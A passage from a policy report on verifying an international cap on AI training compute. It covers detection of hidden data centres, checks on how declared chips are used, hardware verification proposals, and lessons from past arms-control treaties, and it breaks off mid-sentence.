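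| H100 | 7,700 | 152 days |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 8,400 | 139 days |
| GB200 NVL72 | 15,000 | 78 days |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 22,900 | 51 days |

The times assume the same 50% utilisation as before. Cooling also uses power, so a site with a total supply of 10 MW would hold somewhat fewer chips. Even so, a site just small enough to escape Clymer's program could hold almost three times as much computing in 2028 as it would with H100s. At the 2028 rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft permits outside its register would draw about 7 kW, roughly as much as an electric shower.

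For the first search after a treaty takes effect, the lower rows matter only if the cheater already owns the chips listed there, because a stock of smuggled H100s will not become more efficient. But if new chips can still escape monitoring, each generation will let a hidden site do more computation without becoming easier to detect.

### False alarms

Searchers also have to distinguish the hidden site from legitimate data centres that resemble it. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They thought the first range was probably too low because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites. The industry has also grown since then.

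Suppose exactly one more site of this size contains a hidden, forbidden cluster. Analysts have a test that has a 90% chance of flagging it but also flags 5% of innocent data centres. They then apply a second, equally accurate test based on unrelated evidence, and keep only the sites that both tests flag.

| Innocent data centres | Flagged by one test | Chance that a flagged site is the right one | Flagged by both tests | Chance that a flagged site is the right one |
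|---|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 17 | 5% | 1 | 49% |
| 1,325 | 66 | 1.3% | 3 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2% | 25 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 0.06% | 75 | 1% |

Two good tests narrow the sites above 10 MW to a list short enough for a government to investigate each one closely. If the search covers all sites above 0.1 MW, dozens of innocent sites remain on the list. Requiring a site to fail both tests also lowers the chance of catching a hidden data centre, from 90% with one test to 81%.

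The example's assumptions favour the searcher. No known test works as well at 0.1 MW as at 10 MW. The hidden cluster also need not look like a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States has millions of commercial customers with comparable loads. If a million buildings were candidates, the same two tests would wrongly flag 2,500 of them.

Independent evidence is also hard to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly treat satellite images and power records as independent. For many buildings they are, but a cryptocurrency mine has both the cooling equipment and the steady load, so both methods would probably mistake it for an AI data centre. Most of the methods also have trouble detecting small sites, which have less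 cooling equipment, use less power and employ fewer people.

A register of declared sites would shorten the list of flagged buildings considerably, because analysts could cross off the declared sites and ask why the rest were not on the register. Ordinary data centres without AI chips would remain on the list, since the MIRI draft does not require anyone to declare them and they can look the same from outside as AI data centres. Inspectors could manage to check seventy-five flagged buildings if they were allowed inside. Without entry, the searching government has to either accuse its treaty partner based on a photograph or keep watching.

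### The MIRI timetable

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how states could find existing chips and bring them under monitoring, starting with the largest clusters. Their target date for each size of cluster almost exactly matches the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the cap.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for locating it |
|---|---|---|
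| More than 10,000 | 1.2 days or less | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | 12 days or less | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | 117 days or less | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | 2 years or less | Year 2 |

The times are for the smallest clusters in each range, so larger ones would finish sooner. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap within three hours. On the first day, domestic authorities and international staff would go to the main data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. By day ten, they would be questioning builders and server sellers, and international teams would investigate every site with unusually high power use. By day 100, they would be moving the contents of smaller sites into secured buildings, and international inspectors would accompany all major transfers. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would take the rest of the two years.

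These dates are plausible for a country whose government wants the search to succeed. Most of the work in the first hundred days depends on that government, which would collect declarations, demand sales records, send inspectors and pay owners to hand over their chips. It could also run sting operations against illegal dealers, which Scher and colleagues think foreign governments could not do without raising serious objections about sovereignty. They give no date for finding a secret project run by the state itself, and propose satellite monitoring, inspections and interviews for as long as the agreement lasts.

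### The odds of finding a secret project

Published estimates of how much computing power a state could hide are rough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–Chinese agreement called Plan A. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this range, an 80% interval, in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a future world stock of more than 100 million. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

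The same percentages of the 20.2 million stock discussed earlier would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. With 20,000, a secret project could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^26 in 58 days. Plan A lets declared projects go on developing. A summary of it by Rodriguez and Cox reports that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is a reasonable defence under Plan A, but a strict compute cap stops the declared projects, so a secret project with 1% of the world's chips could take the lead.

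The estimate also covers only the acquisition of chips. Its median of 1.5 million explicitly does not account for the chance that the cluster is found once it is running. Koopmanschap and Barten say that chance depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that other governments have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project. Most of their chance of catching it would then come before training begins. If they started looking only when training began, they would have a 2% chance of catching a cluster of 10,000 H100s before it reached 10^25 FLOP, and an 18% chance before 10^26. If they also watched for the 18 months in which the state bought the chips, prepared the building and recruited staff, the chances would rise to 61% and 67%. A state that hid its cluster before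 the treaty took effect would already have completed most of that preparation. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start gathering intelligence on one another's clusters before the agreement enters into force.

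## Can the use of declared chips be checked?

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and says the chips only run existing models for users, as the MIRI draft allows. If the chips are secretly used for training instead, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. Verifiers have to find out what the chips are computing, preferably without learning secrets such as model weights or users' messages.

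### What training looks like from outside

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step. They compute for a few seconds, exchange results and repeat, so heavy traffic flows between servers at regular intervals and power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips that serve users mostly work in smaller groups, and their load follows the hours when people are awake. Training also takes more memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter because it keeps running averages that guide each adjustment. Serving users takes about two bytes per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs at least 20 H100s for training but only three to serve users.

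MIRI suggests that a host could let verifiers study sample workloads for a while to learn which patterns of power use and network traffic go with permitted work. The verifiers could then monitor from outside.

These differences are shrinking. In the reinforcement learning example given earlier, 20 of every 26 operations went to generating attempts, which is inference. Low-communication training needs much less traffic between sites. Developers now serve their largest models to users on many closely linked chips, which makes inference look more like training. Operators can also disguise workloads. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a state's workloads from power use and similar measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adds that such classification is too coarse for many rules, since it may distinguish training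 from inference but not permitted training from forbidden training.

### Snapshots, records and re-running

The most detailed early proposal has chips keep evidence of their own work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the following steps (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022):

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy. The firmware records a hash, a short string computed from the data that practically no other data would produce.
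2. For each training run, the developer keeps a record of the training data in order, the settings, the random seed and full copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier at first receives only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must name the training record that produced it.
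5. The developer loads that record onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier's program starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the next stretch of training, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. It cannot demand an exact match, because hardware introduces small random differences.
6. If the record passes, the program reads from it how much compute the run used.

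The snapshots have to come at random moments, or the operator could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.

One incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so inspectors need to visit only some of the chips. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds such a snapshot, then:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − q)^s

where s is the number of chips inspected. The value of q is the share of chips in the forbidden run multiplied by the chance that a chip has saved a snapshot since the last round. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average and inspections every 30 days, which makes that second factor 95%.

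An owner of 100,000 H100s who secretly performs 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would need about 3,860 chips at Shavit's assumed rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. That is 3.9% of the total, so q is 3.7%, and inspectors would need to examine 62 chips that month for a 90% chance of catching the run. If the owner spread the run over a year, it would need only 317 chips, but each would face twelve rounds of inspection. Inspectors would then need to examine about 63 chips a month for the same chance of catching the run over the year.

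| Forbidden run | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, world stock of 20.2 million | Inspectors for the world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,640 | 1.5 million | 1,540 |
| 10^25 | 763 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^26 | 75 | 15,400 | 15 |

The last column uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. A cap of 10^25 would need fewer inspectors than the IAEA had in 2021 (about 280), and a cap of 10^24 would need more than five times that number. The figures for the world stock matter because a government could have several companies each lend a few chips to one run. Newer, faster chips do not reduce the inspectors' work, because a run also needs fewer of them.

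A snapshot taken before a run passes the cap doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's scheme therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem because it requires approval from 10^22 FLOP upwards, so nearly every snapshot from an unapproved run to 10^24 FLOP would be evidence of a violation.

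Step 5 is the least secure. Suppose a training record has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 60 of them at random, which takes 6% of the original computation. If the developer has falsified 50 segments, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance is 6%. Researchers have shown ways to forge records that pass earlier versions of this test, and Shavit's version has to withstand a state willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. The verifier's one advantage is that the developer must commit to a record without knowing all the tests it will face.

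Shavit also considers a developer who reports one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. The MIRI drafts' limit on individual runs seems to allow this. He would require every run to start from random numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them. That works for training from scratch, but a treaty that also permits further training of existing models would need another rule, such as the cumulative count suggested earlier.

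Chips used for climate modelling and other science are also hard to check, because their memory holds no model weights. Shavit would exempt a fraction of chips from logging until there is a reliable way to recognise such work, but under a strict cap, even a few dozen exempt chips would be too many.

### Taps and meters

Other designs attach separate devices to the cluster instead of relying on the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes network taps that hash all data passing through every wire between a cluster and the outside world. An auditor can later choose some of the hashes and demand the original data, which the owner sends to a separate facility that protects the owner's secrets. If the data do not match the hashes, the owner has submitted false data.

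Two governments may not trust the same processor to do the checking. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which powerful chips re-run samples of the work in rooms with no outside connection, while small, simple devices do the jobs on which security depends, such as hashing, comparing results and controlling what information leaves. These devices are much easier to examine for hidden functions than an AI chip with billions of transistors.

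Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the boundary would have an upfront cost below 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or less than $100,000 for a $1 billion site. But a cluster can train on data that is already inside, and the traffic between its chips never crosses the boundary. Taps between the chips would capture that traffic but are harder to build. Baker and colleagues explain that engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced networking hardware, which is often proprietary or in the same package as the AI chip. The taps would also be useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the keys.

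Boundary taps can show that declared work took place, but the verifier also has to account for the remaining time to show that the chips did little else. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If re-running samples suggests that the declared work needed 6.5 million, the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the other 0.7 million, two and a half times the MIRI cap. The operator may say, quite likely truthfully, that chips stood idle at night.

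Power meters can test a claim that chips were idle, since idle chips draw much less power. Baker and colleagues would look for three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that run slower than they should, power use that the declared jobs do not explain, and detailed physical measurements (possibly including power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions) that do not fit the declared job.

Measuring a site's work precisely enough is difficult. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1% could conceal the work of 1,000 chips. They would need three years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 12 days to reach 10^24. To rule out a 10^24 run over a whole year, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.03% of the site's work, and the site's efficiency probably varies by more than that from week to week in ordinary operation. One sensor per chip would reduce the error but would require making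 and installing millions of devices, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Security built into the chip

The most precise evidence of what an AI chip has done would come from the chip itself. Baker and colleagues begin with secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved control software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. With confidential computing, a related feature, two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have inspected. The chip runs the program, releases only the result, and signs a statement that this program produced that result.

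Nvidia already sells this feature in its recent AI chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The three inspected one another's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. Harack thinks the method could work at scale today for commercial models, but he does not expect it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, because it was not designed to.

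Other mechanisms would prevent a chip from doing forbidden work. Under offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024, a chip slows down unless it periodically receives a new licence, which the verifier grants only if the chip's records are in order. Hidden chips would also slow down once their licences expired. But a long licence leaves time to cheat. If licences last 30 days, 390 H100s hidden just after renewal could still reach 10^24 FLOP.

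Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, put the controls in a second, secure processor beside the AI chip. As Scher and Thiergart describe the proposal, this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips it can exchange data with. An enclosure that detects tampering could destroy the chip. A version that attaches to existing chips would avoid the long wait for new chips.

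Governments may dislike the features that make these mechanisms effective. A foreign licensing authority could shut down a country's AI industry during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. Alternatively, the host could issue its own licences while the verifier watches, so that the verifier knows which chips are active but cannot stop them.

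The security record of existing chips is poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers can rarely fix hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also mention evidence of improvement. Hobbyists routinely removed the restrictions on iPhones in the early 2010s, but there is now no public method for doing so on an up-to-date iPhone. But a state that controls the building, the staff and perhaps the chip factory is a much stronger opponent than an iPhone's owner.

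### Slowing the links between chips

A treaty could make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips may communicate, instead of monitoring what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could still carry a model's output, because text takes little bandwidth. At the generous speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s running a 100-billion-parameter model would produce about 630,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, this needs a link of about 11 megabits per second. Sending one full set of training updates for the same model over that link would take 40 hours.

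This would stop ordinary training across groups, but not necessarily training that uses low-communication methods. With the 150-fold compression discussed earlier, the transfer takes 16 minutes, enough time for the group to complete about 50 training steps of four million tokens each. Such methods need to exchange data roughly once every 50 steps. Real inference is less efficient than this calculation assumes, so verifiers could set the limit perhaps ten times lower. The group would then have to train for about 500 steps between exchanges, and the model's quality would suffer more. A bandwidth limit makes cheating less efficient, but it can't separate training from inference as clearly as it once could.

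Group size also matters, because 128 H100s with no outside link could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, though they would need 25 years to reach 10^26. Bandwidth limits therefore work much better with a high cap. Under the MIRI draft, the groups would have to be closer to 16 chips.

*Article VII* of the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website lets the agency restrict more than bandwidth, including chips' rate of operations, memory speed and numerical precision. Limiting precision would help separate AI from scientific work, which often needs more precise arithmetic. MIRI would go further and have manufacturers design chips that can run models but not train them. Chips specialised for inference already exist, but MIRI warns that a determined state might manage to train on them, so the design would have to prevent training.

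### Inspectors, cameras and the off switch

The oldest methods need the least new technology. Besides counting chips, inspectors can trace cables and check that nobody has bypassed a tap. Data centres already use security cameras, and tamper-evident ones could monitor the racks between visits. To rule out the hidden rooms mentioned earlier, Baker and colleagues propose adapting a practice of the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its plans during construction.

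None of this reveals what a running chip is computing, because training and inference look the same on camera. But inspectors can confirm that a chip is not running, and the power-off rule in the MIRI drafts relies on this.

Switching off a data centre also lets inspectors use a power meter to rule out small forbidden runs, provided that they have checked for other power supplies. The meter is not precise enough to do this while the site is busy. By the estimate of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, a hundred chips draw about 130 kW, which is easy to miss because it is only 0.1% of the load when the whole site is running. If everything is meant to be off, the operator cannot explain a draw of that size.

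At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 idle H100s are $3 billion of hardware earning nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten see the more elaborate methods as ways to avoid this cost by letting permitted work continue, which should also make governments more willing to join.

### Six layers, four tasks

No single method covers everything, so Baker and colleagues arrange the methods in six layers. Each layer should eventually address four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, confirming that it obeyed the rules, finding undeclared work on known chips, and finding hidden chips. The table shows what each layer could add at a declared site.

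| Layer | What it could still catch if others fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Small undeclared jobs that meters miss | Partly on sale; probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | False reports from a compromised chip | Simple at the boundary; hard between chips |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Work that the chips do not log and the taps do not see | Methods of analysis incomplete |
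| Whistleblower programmes | Tampering with the monitoring devices | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent cover stories | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Collusion that the host conceals from inspectors | In use already; reliability unclear |

The layers of verification reinforce each other. To defeat a chip's security, a government might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to alter the hardware and managers to keep them quiet, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Not everyone on a project like these would need to know about a forbidden run, and fewer people will be needed as AI takes over more of the engineering.

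Adding layers of verification does not help if they all leave the same gap. If verifiers have a 95% chance of catching misuse of declared chips and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheater will build a hidden site and face a 20% chance of detection.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and warn that the methods might not work for smaller amounts of compute. Two thousand H100s running for three months perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the MIRI cap. They also expect verification to get harder as compute requirements fall, and see it as a way to buy time to prepare defences against new abilities.

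*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the harsher assumptions that developers can train across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armed forces will use the same kinds of chips for secret work. Its plan relies on a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. At each ordinary site, chips with confidential computing, network devices, or both produce hashes of the work done there. The owner later sends the original data to the neutral site, where agreed programs check it and release only the verdict. Using both sources of hashes would prevent a flaw in one from discrediting the other.

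Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the AI chip might take only several months to design, build and install if governments made them a priority, while new features inside the chip would take several years to design and spread. Their optimism depends on political will, and the shorter estimate is for equipment that nobody had yet deployed at scale. They also trust human sources less than Baker and colleagues do, saying that interviews and whistleblowing can start quickly but that an agreement should not depend on them alone.

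The running overhead is harder to estimate. In Shavit's scheme, it comes from pausing chips to take snapshots, storing model copies of perhaps several terabytes each, and re-running samples. He notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, but does not predict how large it would be.

### From estimates to prototypes

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that, with a proper effort, engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years. The actual effort has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in general. As of early 2025, most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work.

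Engineers have since begun to build equipment. The engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. Some other work is less advanced. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents a design with network taps and asks readers to look for flaws on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

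The most useful test of monitoring devices may be one that tries to make them fail. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a plan to fit such devices to two servers with eight H100s each and let an independent team attack them. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the devices fail. According to Amodo, the attackers are government-funded. Lucid is also preparing a site in Sunnyvale, California, for outside researchers. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet there but does not guarantee that it will contain AI chips.

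These are the developers' own accounts, and the scale is tiny. Lucid's 16 H100s are the most the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared. A successful test would show that the devices resist skilled attackers for a time. It would be weaker evidence of how they would perform on 100,000 chips in a building where the host government controls access.

The companies that would have to install such devices have shown some interest. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

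### How much can hardware replace visits?

Scher and Thiergart, researchers at MIRI, start from physical access. They would first locate the chips, then set aside those that could not support a large run, and only then check how the rest are used. This order seems sound, because verifiers cannot use one chip's reports to learn about chips that do not report. They also argue that access can often substitute for immature technology, since inspectors could begin counting chips at once, while most of the technical methods need years of work.

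Harack relies more on cryptography. Both sides can examine a program line by line to confirm that it releases only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector also sees and remembers things unrelated to the treaty. If this method proves secure against states, inspectors would rarely need to see sensitive data. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect offline licensing to reduce inspectors' ongoing involvement.

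The evidence so far supports MIRI's view that inspectors must visit in person. Attackers have repeatedly broken commercial security hardware, while the OpenMined demonstration took place among organisations that wanted it to succeed. Shavit's scheme depends heavily on what chips record but still includes physical checks. He reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but he thinks most such attacks leave damage an inspector could find. Harack and colleagues also assume that both sides inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously.

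The two camps differ more over what happens afterwards. The case for hardware is stronger here, because an inspector who has confirmed that the taps and seals are intact does not need to read anyone's training data. As another compromise, Shavit suggests that hosts who want no foreigners in their data centres could remove the storage from a randomly chosen server and send the rest of the server to a neutral site for examination.

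Hardware that makes hidden chips stop working could eventually further reduce the need for visits, but only after chips with this hardware had replaced most of those now in use. H100s without such locks will keep working for years, and a government that refused inspectors until the new hardware was common could use them unobserved in the meantime.

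## What happened to arms treaties with weak or missing inspection?

Governments have often signed arms treaties that they could only partly verify. Some held for a decade or more, but parties to others built forbidden weapons on a large scale before anyone could prove it.

| Treaty | What outsiders could check | What they could not | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number of battleships | Exact tonnage | No race in battleships until the mid-1930s |
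| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Some underground tests, which it left out | Testing moved underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile silos and submarines | Warheads on each missile | Fewer new launchers, many more warheads |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Almost nothing | Work inside laboratories | A secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear safeguards before 1991 | Declared material | Undeclared sites | Iraq's secret programme, then wider inspection rights |
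| INF Treaty, 1987 | Declared bases, and one factory gate in each country | Other factories | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared stocks and plants | Undeclared sites, unless a member demands an inspection | Syria kept undeclared weapons |
| New START, 2010 | Launchers, and warheads while inspections lasted | Warheads after March 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |

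### Limits that spies and satellites could check

The Washington treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Each government had to declare a new ship's tonnage and the date work began, but nobody had a right to inspect the dockyard. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show why the parties thought this was enough. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty called inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". It expected to hear of any new battleship from one source or another. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought a small excess hardly mattered and a large one would be noticed. The limits held until the 1930s, when Japan decided it no longer wanted them.

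SALT I froze the number of launchers the United States and the Soviet Union had for long-range missiles. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite and promised not to hide its own. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the agreement possible, since talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964.

The SALT I negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could detect them. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more on each missile. A cap on training compute would similarly encourage a shift to better algorithms and more computation at run time.

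### Bans that nobody could fully check

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to be able to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. In the end they left underground tests out of the ban and carried out more than a thousand of them over the following decades.

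The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is probably the closest precedent for a compute cap, because it set a numerical limit that outsiders had to measure indirectly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Many seismologists disagreed. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size. The United States ratified the treaty only in 1990, after both sides had agreed to measurements at the test sites. Verifiers who estimated the size of a training run from a data centre's power use could expect similar disputes.

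The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government was expanding a secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

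Former insiders have said many of them assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme, but without inspections it had no good way to show this.

Inspecting biological facilities would have been hard in any case. War on the Rocks cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on the difficulty of distinguishing weapons work from ordinary industry, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Members later tried to negotiate an inspection protocol, but the talks failed, partly over commercial secrets, biodefence research and export controls.

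### Repairs after a failure

Iraq accepted nuclear inspections throughout the 1980s, but the IAEA checked only the material that Iraq had declared. Even when the accounts of that material were good, they gave no evidence about anything else. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a complex that the agency visited regularly, in buildings its inspectors never entered.

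The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear activity, including research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors may visit more sites at short notice and take samples from surfaces, soil and air. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but adoption is optional. The change took six years and followed a war that had given inspectors access Iraq would never have granted voluntarily.

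The negotiators of the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, found a way to limit what inspectors saw. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Under the final treaty, each country kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one missile factory in the other. The Soviet plant still made a permitted missile, so the Americans used a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of the permitted one. Coe and Vaynman note that the Americans understood some violations could still go undetected.

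The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile starting in about 2008. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at the old gate would not have seen the cruise missile, because a different factory made it.

### A right that nobody has used

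The Chemical Weapons Convention gives member states the strongest inspection right in any of these treaties. A member state may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection only if three quarters of the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours.

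No member had asked for a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for special missions, in Syria and elsewhere. The OPCW's staff are not allowed to begin an investigation themselves, as its Director-General reminded members in OPCW (2025).

In Syria, the failure to use the right to demand an inspection may have left chemical weapons undiscovered. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States and its allies bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors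 and the new authorities found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in chemical weapons activity.

Demanding a challenge inspection is risky for the accuser, which may have to reveal what its spies know, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can face a demand for an inspection in return. The right to demand inspections did not deter Syria from cheating. It may have deterred other states, but deterrence would leave no record.

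Inspectors also need money. The Straits Times reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its dues, and may have to pause the destruction of weapons in Syria.

### How New START lost its inspectors

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It filled the gap that SALT I had left by letting inspectors choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections.

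All of these took place before March 2020, when both sides agreed to pause visits because of the coronavirus pandemic. Talks on resuming them failed. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia barred it, claiming that resuming visits would give the Americans "unilateral advantages", according to the Arms Control Association. Russia formally suspended both inspections and data exchanges on 28 February 2023, according to the association's *New START on the Brink*. The US State Department had already concluded that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the warhead limit, according to the association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

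New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) says the United States and Russia now have no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals, for the first time in decades. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. Washington was not interested because China is enlarging its arsenal, and the United States will consider only agreements that include China.

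So the warhead limit went without inspections for almost six years. Satellite counts of silos, submarines and bombers still gave a rough upper bound on the number of deployed warheads. Satellites would help less with a data centre, because a government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run on the same chips that day without changing anything outside the building.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

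Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their arms and letting each other check. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors who can find forbidden weapons can usually find other things too, such as targets, weaknesses and permitted weapons. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the rarity, because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

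They set this out in a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a discount for time, the first state will keep to a deal if:

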